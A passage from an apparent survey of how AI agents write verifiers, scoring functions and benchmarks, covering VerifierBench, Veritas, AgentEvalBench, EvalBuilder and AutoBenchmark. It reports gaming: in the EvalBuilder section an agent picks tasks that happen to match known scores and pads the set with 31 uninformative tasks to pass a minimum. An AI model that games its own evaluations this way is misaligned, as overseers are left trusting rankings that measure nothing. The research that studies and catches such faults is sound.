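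About two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers were good and, if anything, slightly too lenient, while the remaining third were useless. Although the verifiers were too strict overall, loosening the good ones would mostly let in more invalid candidates. Finding the useless third would help more. Testing the verifiers on a single correct solution would identify nearly all of the useless ones, but the agent doesn't have a correct solution unless it solves the task itself.

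### From code to verdict in a banking task

One of these failures came from a τ²-bench task set in a simulated bank. The agent being judged must submit the card application a customer requested and record the reason for a closure. GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code at low effort, wrote a verifier for this task.

The verifier was supposed to reject candidates that made unrelated changes to the bank's records. GPT-6 Astra implemented this with an allowlist of tools, and a call to any other tool led to a FAIL. The allowlist omitted `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, which looks up a customer's past disputes without changing any records. This tool was in the task's public tool list, which GPT-6 Astra could read.

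The hidden valid solutions look up the dispute history with a tool that wasn't on the verifier's list, so the verifier classified the lookup as an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and returned FAIL. It never replayed the candidate's actions in the simulated bank, so it didn't check whether the application and the closure reason were in place. All nine valid candidates failed this way.

GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the verifier on a solution it believed was correct. That solution didn't look up the dispute history, so it couldn't have exposed the gap in the list. The test also returned FAIL for an unrelated reason. The agent had used up the 20 runs it was allowed in the simulated environment for exploring and testing combined, so the verifier couldn't replay the solution. The agent submitted the verifier anyway, acknowledging in its final message that it hadn't finished testing on a correct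 solution.

Yin and colleagues describe seven other verifiers that were released without having accepted any correct solution. One was for a shop task in which the customer's order contains three office items: a mechanical keyboard, headphones and an office chair. The verifier identified office items using a word list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid candidates.

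### Self-tests that share the verifier's mistake

Finishing the self-tests isn't enough either. For a bug in Django, GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier that was meant to stop patches from tampering with the tests. It rejected a patch if the path of any changed file met this condition:

`path.endswith(('conftest.py', 'sitecustomize.py', '__init__.py'))`

The first two names belong to files that can affect how tests run. But `__init__.py` is also the name of many ordinary source files, and all four valid patches in the hidden set edit one. The verifier rejected all four patches before running any code.

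This verifier had passed its self-tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote a correct patch, a wrong patch and an empty one, and after it had fixed several problems with running them, the verifier accepted the correct patch and rejected the other two. However, the correct patch edited a different file, `query.py`, and more correct patches to that file would also have passed. More wrong patches wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because they should be rejected whether or not the file-name rule is justified. In three other conditions, GPT-6 Astra wrote verifiers for the same bug without this rule, and they accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones.

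Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. The model's own test solutions share its verifier's mistaken assumption, as with the ring-layout shortcut in circle packing. In a DNA-analysis task, for example, one argument could be omitted because it defaulted to "insertion". Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a verifier that treated a missing argument as empty text and therefore as an error. Every correct candidate in its self-tests included the argument, so the self-tests passed, but the verifier then rejected four of the nine hidden valid candidates.

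GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a verifier for the same booking-cancellation task in two harnesses, Codex and Pi, and the better-tested verifier was less accurate. The Codex verifier passed its self-tests but rejected all seven valid candidates because it required a data format that the task didn't. In Pi, a technical fault blocked the self-test, but the verifier judged all 27 candidates correctly.

Coding agents that test their own programs have the same problem. *FeatureArc* (2026) studied agents that build software in stages, and compared runs of the same stage in which the agent's last self-test passed with runs in which it failed. The hidden tests passed in 52.9% of the stages with a passing self-test and 47.9% of those with a failing one, so a passing self-test was weak evidence that the work was right. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests and code together, and attributes most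 of the agent's failures to code that passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden ones. In those cases, the tests and code were consistent with each other, but both missed part of the required behaviour.

### How far to trust the scores

The ranking uses one verifier per model and task, and Yin and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between models were statistically significant. In the GPT-6 Astra batch, if about a third of the tasks score 0 and the rest average 89, the standard error from the choice of 222 tasks alone is roughly three points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise. The models ranked second to fifth are within 1.1 points of each other, so their order is unreliable, but the gap between 62.1 and 10.6 is far too large to be chance. The ranking omits newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026.

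The explanations for the failures are less certain than the scores. Yin and colleagues picked 16 verifiers whose false rejections they could trace to a check that the task didn't justify. These account for 119 of the roughly 2,250 false rejections in the GPT-6 Astra batch, or about 5%. The cases show how a verifier can reject valid work, but not how often each mistake occurs. The researchers also didn't remove the faulty checks and rerun the verifiers, which would have shown whether anything else was wrong with them.

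The scores measure agreement with the reference verifiers, which may still be wrong after the audit. Mutation testing can show that the hidden cases exercise every rule in the source verifier, but it can't reveal a rule that is missing from the verifier and that nobody thought of when building the cases.

Zhang and colleagues audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks and found many missing rules of this kind. On 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks they examined in τ²-bench, the verifier rejected a candidate that did nothing but accepted at least one that was almost right, such as a solution missing one required step. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the researchers deleted one block of changes at a time from the correct patch. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still received full marks. Another benchmark's verifier, for a task that assigns transactions to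 customers, compared only five totals and gave full marks when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

These official verifiers mostly erred by accepting wrong work, whereas the generated ones' errors were mostly rejections of correct work. A generated verifier loses points when it correctly rejects work that the official one accepts. This could explain some of the disagreement in VerifierBench, but probably not much. GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected 67 of the 222 reference solutions, and these are the clearest false rejections because a lenient official verifier can't account for them.

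VerifierBench has no separate set of human labels for checking the reference verifiers. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored 2,160 runs from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks in several ways and had two people label 120 of them. A language model judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's official score on only 56.2% of runs, so a very repeatable evaluator can still measure something different from the official score. In 11 of the runs, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them, while a simple rule that compared expected changes with actual ones caught all 11.

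### Benchmarks of generated software tests

Researchers were grading machine-written tests before VerifierBench, mostly for short programming problems. Several of their benchmarks focus on whether the tests catch faulty programs. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) gives overall scores of 36.5% for GPT-4.1 and 43.8% for Qwen3-32B, far below human experts. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) used 1,840 contest problems, each with about 37 incorrect human submissions. Tests written directly by language models often caught fewer than 60% of these incorrect programs. Programs written by the models passed the models' own tests much more easily than the official ones, an early sign of the shared mistakes described above.

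Other benchmarks also penalise tests for rejecting correct work. *AutoCode* (2025) reports how often tests accept wrong programs and how often they reject correct ones, using the official verdicts of programming contests as the reference. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) has models write executable specifications, which are code that defines the allowed inputs and correct outputs. It then tests the specifications on valid and invalid examples of both. VerifierBench extends this scoring to agents' work, where a verdict can depend on a conversation or a database.

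The tests that agents write for whole applications look too lenient, whereas the verifiers in VerifierBench were too strict. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. It then ran the tests on each real application and on an average of 74 deliberately broken versions of it. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, meaning that the real application passed them. But the best agent, based on Claude Opus 5, caught only 55.5% of the broken versions.

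Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Egashira and colleagues discard every test that the real application fails before they count how many broken versions the remaining tests catch. A verifier's invalid tests are not filtered out this way, and if every test must pass, a single invalid one makes the verifier reject correct work. Of the tests written with Claude Opus 5, 96.1% were valid. If mistakes were independent, a suite of 100 such tests would accept the real application with probability 0.961¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. In practice mistakes cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but a suite can still be a bad verifier when almost all of its tests are valid.

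Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ran complete test suites this way. Four models wrote the suites from a specification alone, and a correct implementation by human developers passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. VerifierBench, by a different group of researchers, also found low acceptance rates on different tasks.

Cuadron and Gupta's results also raise a doubt about VerifierBench's high rejection rates. Yin and colleagues made its invalid candidates on purpose, by leaving out steps or altering values, and such faults may be easier to spot than agents' accidental ones. Cuadron and Gupta instead collected wrong implementations that agents had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct one for the same request. Ten models then reviewed the code, and in nearly all reviews they wrote and ran tests. On VerifierBench's scale, the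 best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 15 and GPT-6 Astra about 1. Claude Opus 5.5's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in 12.8% of the pairs, and no other model's tests did better.

These pairs are unusually hard because the agent that wrote each wrong version had failed to catch the mistake. The reviewers also judged one piece of code at a time rather than writing a verifier in advance. But GPT-6 Astra scored 75.8 on VerifierBench's code tasks, and such a large gap suggests its verifiers would reject far fewer wrong patches if the mistakes were ones that agents really make.

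## Getting the best checker an agent can write

An agent may write a bad verifier because its model is weak or because the test gave a capable model a poor setup. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute names better prompts and tool access as two ways to improve a model's performance after training. For an agent that writes verifiers, the harness, the time limit and the number of test runs also matter.

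A low score therefore shows only that a model failed in one particular setup. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that compares elicitation methods, people have often found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR result that changing the elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than changing the model version.

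METR (2024) proposed sorting failures by how easily testers could fix them. "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or an agent submitting unchecked work with plenty of budget left, have a simple fix that works on every task. Testers should fix these wherever they occur, even in the final test. "Real" failures, such as misunderstanding a technical concept, have no obvious fix, so testers try to reduce them on practice tasks and then count the ones that remain. The third category, tradeoffs, covers habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task. METR called these guidelines informed guesses and had not tested the categories in an experiment.

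### Harnesses and reasoning effort in VerifierBench

The main VerifierBench ranking used one harness, Pi. Yin and colleagues also tried 17 other combinations of model and harness, and four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Pi | Claude Code | Codex | mini-swe | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.0 | 66.2 | not run | not run | not run |
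| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.9 | 46.3 | 26.2 | 35.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 40.2 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 40.5 | 39.9 |

No harness was best for every model, and a company's own harness wasn't always best for its models. OpenAI's Codex lowered the scores of all four OpenAI models that ran in it. With its Codex score, GPT-5.6 Sol would have ranked fifteenth of 19 instead of fourth. Google's Gemini CLI raised Gemini 3.5 Flash from 35.7 to 50.7 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 14.2 to 5.0.

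The generated programs show some of the reasons. In a task about exchanging an item, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code carried out the exchange in the simulated shop and used the result as the expected state. Its verifier accepted all nine valid candidates. In Pi, the same model wrote a verifier that relied on replaying an exchange the model had never managed to run, and it accepted none. But the harness wasn't the only difference, because reasoning effort was high in the surviving Claude Code records for this model, and reasoning was off in the Pi records that include the setting.

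Yin and colleagues tested reasoning effort separately by having GPT-6 Astra write all 222 verifiers at low and at high effort. The overall score hardly changed with high effort, rising from 59.0 to 59.5 in Pi and falling from 60.5 to 59.2 in Claude Code. High effort raised scores on code patches by 3.8 points in Pi and 1.4 in Claude Code, but lowered them in the simulated worlds by 5.4 and 3.6 points. It also made some verifiers laxer. On function-call tasks in Pi, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more valid candidates but also 128 more invalid ones.

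The losses in the simulated worlds may come from the limit of 20 environment runs per task. Of the 127 tasks that allow such runs, the agent in Pi hit the limit on 4 at low effort and 77 at high effort. In Claude Code, it hit the limit on 21 at low effort and 98 at high effort. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the high-effort agent in Pi used up its runs before it first wrote the verifier, so it had none left for testing. Yin and colleagues recommend reserving some runs for the final version, but they didn't try this or a higher limit. More reasoning might still help an agent that has runs left for testing.

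Harnesses matter less for some other abilities. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR measured the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's general-purpose harnesses, even though their developers had optimised them for their own models. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR also read the runs in which Claude Code and Codex did badly and rescored some that had failed for technical reasons. VerifierBench instead counts a missing or crashed verifier as wrong, which may be part of why harnesses appear to matter more there. On a task with a limited number of queries, METR also saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code repeatedly use up most of them on a script that didn't print the answers.

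### Veritas

Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a harness designed for writing verifiers. It consists of OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, with three additions.

The *evidence header* lists what the verifier will be able to see. An agent explores the task environment before any candidate exists, and can easily assume that the verifier will see the same things. On τ²-bench, the verifier gets the conversation and the state of the database before and after it. The database overrides the conversation wherever it can answer a question, because an agent can say it cancelled a booking without doing so. If no evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier must leave that requirement unchecked.

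The *domain rule library* supplies requirements that a task doesn't state, such as getting a customer's confirmation before a refund. It contains 19,603 short rules in folders, and the agent searches them for relevant ones. Most concern finance and law, and only 775 come from τ²-bench's airline and banking material. The agent uses the library only when the verifier will receive a record of the candidate's actions. Among the four main benchmarks, this happens only on τ²-bench.

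The *authoring principles* are nine rules that apply to every task:

1. Infer the expected outcome from the task alone.
2. Check the results that the task requires, and ignore how the candidate reached them.
3. Reject candidates that do nothing, do only part of the task or merely claim success.
4. Accept correct candidates that differ in wording, order or format.
5. Never write a verifier that always gives the same verdict.
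6. Don't look for official answers or use remembered ones.
7. Always deliver a file, and make it cope with missing or malformed input.
8. Use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong.
9. Before finishing, check that the file loads and contains the required function.

A model proposed the last two after seeing counts of earlier failures. Zhang and colleagues kept them because agreement with the official verdicts rose on validation tasks.

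### Certified labels and Cohen's kappa

To score the verifiers, Zhang and colleagues built 1,009 candidates for 268 tasks and labelled them with the official verifiers' verdicts. They first audited these verdicts with checks much like VerifierBench's, but did the repeat runs and mutation testing only on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. They call the candidates that survived the audit *certified*. Wrong candidates that the official verifier had accepted were dropped, so that a generated verifier wouldn't lose points for correctly rejecting them.

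Their measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), with pₑ = vt + (1 − v)(1 − t).

Here pₒ is the share of candidates on which the verdict matches the label, v is the share of PASS among the verdicts, and t is the share of PASS among the labels. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are valid, and a verifier passes 30 of them and 10 of the invalid ones. Its verdicts match the labels on 80 candidates, so pₒ = 0.8. Both v and t are 0.4, so pₑ = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and κ = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a verifier that rejects everything gets 0. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong, which can push the score below 0.

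All the harnesses in this table ran the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas | Used in designing Veritas? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 | No, added afterwards |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 | No, added afterwards |

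The spread among ordinary harnesses is better supported than Veritas's lead. Veritas came first on all four benchmarks, but its lead of 0.06 on τ²-bench is smaller than the 0.08 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. The two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues added after finalizing the design are better evidence, although they have few tasks. The three additions raised OpenCode's score from 0.34 to 0.47 on one and from 0.47 to 0.55 on the other.

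Some low scores have little to do with how well the verifiers judge. On Terminal-Bench, verdicts from Pi's verifiers agreed with the labels more closely than those from any other harness, with a kappa of 0.67. But 67 of the 189 candidates got no verdict, mostly because the harness failed to deliver a working verifier, and that reduced Pi's score to 0.05.

Giving the agent more information without advice on how to use it lowered its score. When Zhang and colleagues removed Veritas's nine principles but kept the header and the library, the score on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below plain OpenCode's 0.56. The agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Even the full version of Veritas was too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

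The additions don't help every model. They helped Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four benchmarks, compared with the harnesses from the models' own makers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, plain Codex beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could be compared. But GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on VerifierBench when it used Codex, so a harness's result on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

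### AgentEvalBench

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader task, in which the model also chooses what to measure. Its benchmark, AgentEvalBench, contains 20 existing agents, such as a trip planner and a hotel search assistant. The model receives an agent's source code, usually with records of its past runs, and writes a program to evaluate it. Each agent comes with one general and one specific request, so there are 40 evaluations per setup.

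Zhou and colleagues found three common failures when Claude Code had no guidance on evaluation:

- *Too many metrics.* An agent that planned first and then wrote the code averaged 12 metrics. Unguided agents favoured quantities such as response times and token counts over whether the evaluated agent had done its job.
- *Oversized code.* The same setup produced 1,902 lines on average, including report generators that nothing used.
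- *Code that departs from the plan.* One plan called for experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code only looked for keywords.

The researchers' own system, EvalAgent, gives Claude Code step-by-step instructions, templates with reusable code, and current documentation for software libraries. The programs it wrote averaged 289 lines. The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run and give meaningful results on the first attempt. An evaluation that returns only zeros or runs on invented data counts as a failure.

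With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Eval@1 rose from 17.5% to 65%, but this overstates the effect of the guidance because the lower figure comes from a single prompt without tools. An unguided agent with a planning stage and the same tools as EvalAgent reached 30%. Another unguided agent, which saw the source code but no records of past runs, reached 60%, partly by running its evaluations on stand-ins instead of real behaviour.

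Much of the gain came from the documentation. Without it, EvalAgent's result with Sonnet 4.5 fell to 20%, because the code used outdated names and formats. With the documentation, nine of the 14 remaining failures came from the same mistake in using one library, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing it would raise Eval@1 to 87.5%. These look like spurious failures in METR's sense, because they prevent an evaluation from running but reveal little about whether the model can design one.

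Eval@1 also doesn't test whether an evaluation is right, since there are no hidden cases with known answers. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's work to the unguided planning agent's in 79.5% of comparisons, with 10.5% tied. The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

### When guidance becomes human help

A tester who writes detailed guidance may end up doing part of the agent's job. METR treats a failure caused by missing knowledge as spurious if a few facts or pieces of advice, included in the prompt for every task, would supply that knowledge, and as real if the agent needs hints specific to one task.

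By this standard, the nine principles in Veritas are elicitation. In one TB-Science task, for example, the agent has to write a method that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals, and the environment contains a placeholder that always returns the plate's centre. Plain OpenCode's verifier checked little more than whether the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. With Veritas, the same model wrote a verifier that simulated damage at three known points and required the method to find each one. The principles only require a verifier to reject candidates that don't really do the task, and they don't mention simulating damage.

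The rule library is closer to human help. In one airline task, a silver member books a basic-economy ticket and wants to use her whole free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one bag, but the agent that writes the verifier can't see the policy. In plain Claude Code, the model found no bags on any existing basic-economy booking and required zero bags, so its verifier rejected the correct booking. With the three additions, it found a rule about silver members on economy tickets from another τ²-bench task and inferred the right number.

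An agent can't reliably work out a company's baggage rules through skill alone, and the seven ordinary harnesses didn't have the library. When Zhang and colleagues removed the library from Veritas, its score on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.47, so the comparison on that benchmark partly measures access to information. Giving every harness the airline's policy would be fairer, since a person writing the verifier would have it too.

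EvalAgent gives the agent more help. Its templates include code for reading records of past runs, and its plan format calls for one to three essential metrics. An agent that follows this format hasn't shown that it would have chosen so few metrics on its own.

For automated search, it matters whether people have to supply guidance again for each new objective. They can write general advice once and reuse it, but a rule library for a new field might take as much expert work as writing the evaluator. Testers can tell general guidance from field-specific guidance by fixing the guidance before choosing the tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench and TB-Science.

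### What a tester should report

No settled standard exists for reporting such tests. The US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its 2026 request for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The experiments above suggest four things to report.

The first result to report is the model's score in each of several harnesses, including the poor ones. Reporting only the best score would exaggerate the model's ability, because the highest of several noisy results is partly luck. For example, if seven harnesses were equally good and repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of seven single runs would be about 0.07 too high on average. Testers can avoid this by using practice tasks to choose the harness and then reporting its score on new tasks.

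Testers should also repeat the whole process, with the agent writing a new verifier each time. Yin and colleagues ran many of their verifiers three times on the hidden cases, but their main ranking used only one verifier per model and task, so it can't show how much an agent's work varies between attempts.

The budget should cover time, tokens and test executions, and the results should include how many attempts hit a limit and at what stage. An agent that runs out of budget before its first draft needs a different remedy from one that runs out during its last self-test. METR also plotted scores against tokens used to see whether scores were still rising when the budget ended.

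Finally, testers should publish the guidance in full, say who wrote it and whether its authors had seen the test tasks, and report the score with and without it. METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and suggests having another team try. Even then, anyone who bases a safety decision on the score needs to leave a margin for improvements that both teams missed.

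## Testing scoring functions that must rank candidates

VerifierBench and Veritas test pass-or-fail verifiers. A pass-or-fail verdict is enough to check finished work, but a search loop also has to choose which failed candidates to build on, and the verdict doesn't show which ones came close. Most searches therefore need a graded score that rises as candidates improve, even while all of them still fail.

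### Why a verdict gives a search no direction

FunSearch groups programs that score the same on every test input, and picks a group with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the group's score and T controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. Within a group, it favours shorter programs. If all programs have the same scores, they form a single group, and the search selects among them only by length.

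Romera-Paredes and colleagues recommend FunSearch for problems with "rich" scoring feedback. They exclude theorem proving because it is unclear how to score a proof that doesn't work yet. But if the problem is to satisfy as many logical conditions in a list as possible, the number satisfied is a natural score. Georgiev and colleagues similarly report that AlphaEvolve excels when the search can improve a smooth score in small steps and sometimes struggles otherwise.

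Graded scores matter even more when the model itself learns during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, kept training a language model on the one problem it was trying to solve. Their method gives each candidate in a batch the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the batch),

where R is the candidate's score and β controls how strongly the best candidates dominate. The model then learns from w − 1, apart from a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. If every candidate scores 0, every weight is 1 and there is nothing to learn from. The method works only with continuous scores, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues call pass-or-fail and other sparse rewards the most important direction for future work.

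One task was to speed up a GPU routine, for which the best human version took 1,371 microseconds. In 25,600 independent attempts, the model produced nothing faster than 5,352 microseconds. An evaluator that only tested whether an attempt beat the human record would have returned 25,600 failures. With speed as the score, the search could reuse its better attempts, which brought the time down to 2,061 microseconds. Training the model on them as well brought it down to 1,203.

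An agent can turn a verifier into a crude scoring function by counting how many checks a candidate passes, but a higher count may not mean a better candidate. In circle packing, where the goal is to maximize the sum of the radii, 26 circles of radius zero satisfy all 429 conditions but have a sum of zero, the lowest possible for a legal layout.

### Comparing two rankings

To test a scoring function, a tester can run it on candidates that the reference evaluator has already scored and compare the two rankings. Take four invented candidates:

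| Candidate | Reference score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 |

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that both evaluators put in the same order. Four candidates make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The evaluators disagree only on AB, so the pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5.

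*Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) compares each candidate's position in the two rankings. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two positions and n is the number of candidates. A and B are each one place out, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones −1, and random ones 0 on average.

The other two measures concern the scores themselves. *Bias* is the agent's average score minus the average reference score, here +0.15. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the agent's scores divided by that of the reference scores, here 0.094 / 0.224 ≈ 0.42, so the agent's scores are closer together than the reference scores.

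A constant bias wouldn't affect a search that uses FunSearch's rule, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the selection probabilities unchanged. Shrinking the differences between scores would affect it. If one group of programs is 16 times as likely to be picked as another, cutting all score differences to a quarter makes it only twice as likely. Lowering the temperature T would correct this, but only if someone notices the problem.

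Another limitation of pairwise accuracy is that it counts every pair equally. Swapping A and B lowers the score no more than swapping C and D, but it would make a search using this evaluator return B instead of A as its best result.

### EvalBuilder

*EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to test whether agents can build a proxy evaluator. The candidates are language models, and the reference ranking comes from an established benchmark of long agent tasks. Running such a benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a cheap substitute that ranked models the same way would be valuable.

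The agent receives the reference scores of seven "visible" models, along with records of their work on the benchmark, and can send these models questions. It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1. It collects the seven models' answers, compares its ranking with the reference ranking, and can revise the tasks or the scoring any number of times.

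After the agent submits, the testers collect new answers from the visible models and from three held-out models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The agent never saw reference scores for the held-out models and was not supposed to be able to query them. Five agents each built one substitute for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) and one for SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks).

| Agent | Reference | All pairs | Visible models only | Pairs with a held-out model | ρ | Bias | Spread |
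|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.47 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.30 | +0.13 | 0.88 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.04 | +0.28 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 | −0.06 | +0.16 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.18 | +0.34 | 0.12 |
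| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.29 | +0.08 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | +0.22 | 0.27 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | +0.02 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.19 | −0.17 | 3.91 |

Pairwise accuracy averages 0.53 over the ten substitutes, barely above chance. The best result, 0.69, means 31 of 45 pairs are in the right order. A random ordering of ten models does at least that well about 8% of the time, so at least one of ten random orderings would probably do so. Zhu and colleagues describe the agents' ability as promising but still limited, which seems generous given these results.

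Accurate scores do not guarantee a good ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's substitute for SWE-bench was off by only 0.03 per model on average, the smallest error of all, but it misordered more than half of the pairs. The ten models' SWE-bench scores are presumably close together, which would make the reference ranking partly noise. Running SWE-bench twice and comparing the two rankings would show how much agreement is possible.

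### Why the rankings fell apart

The substitutes looked much better while the agents were building them. On the answers DeepSeek-V4-Flash had saved, its substitute for SWE-bench put 90% of the visible pairs in the right order. When the testers put the same questions to the same seven models again, its accuracy fell to 55%. Claude Opus 4.7's substitute fell from 80% to 50%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's substitute for Terminal-Bench fell from 90% to 67%. Much of the accuracy was therefore lost before the substitutes were tested on any unfamiliar model.

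DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 90% by choosing tasks to fit the known scores. It wrote a large pool of tasks and kept nine on which the models' results happened to match the reference ranking. The testing software required at least 40 tasks and rejected this version, so the agent added 31 on which all seven models scored the same, leaving the ranking unchanged. With only seven scores to match and many tasks to choose from, some sets of nine will match by luck.

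Other faults were in the scoring code. GPT-5.4's scoring program for SWE-bench rewarded keywords and suitable length. Zhu and colleagues gave it answers containing only each task's keywords, some words about testing, irrelevant padding and a function that did nothing, and these still scored highly. In its substitute for Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 wrote scoring rules for only six cases, and every non-empty answer to any other task received 0.1. All ten models received 0.1 on one such task, which was to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. This helps explain why the spread was only 0.06.

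Claude Opus 4.7 worked more like a careful human author. It found that every visible model got full marks on 42 of its first 50 tasks, replaced many of those tasks, and corrected errors in its own answer key. But its final program stored earlier judgments by task and model name without checking whether the answer had changed, so some visible models' new answers may have received the grades given to their old ones.

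A tester can catch several of these faults with little effort by submitting nonsense answers, checking that clearly different answers get different scores, and deleting stored judgments before the final run.

Each agent in the experiment built only one substitute per reference, so the table can't separate a model's ability from luck. In one of GPT-5.4's runs, the service labelled Kimi K2.5 was actually Kimi K2.6, so the agent had been querying a held-out model. The assignment may also be close to impossible, because answers to short questions may not predict performance on agent tasks that take hours. Testing human experts under the same conditions would help settle whether it can be done.

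### AutoBenchmark

EvalBuilder gives the agent a ranking to reproduce. AutoBenchmark, which Li, Jin and colleagues developed at Meta (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026), can leave the agent to decide what to measure as well as how to measure it. The agent has to build a difficult and worthwhile benchmark for AI research agents.

The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, writes ten tasks with instructions, data, reference solutions and grading criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 and a much weaker model, Muse Glimmer, then attempt them. The agent revises the benchmark after seeing their work and scores, for ten rounds in all. Claude Opus 5 attempts only the best version of the benchmark, and the agent never sees that model's results.

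Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agent at the start. In one run, it received only general rules. In others, a person named the subject in one sentence, or wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. The directed runs produced two benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests whether a model can tell if a scientist's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that earlier studies have refuted.

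| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own choice | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed | 84.4 |

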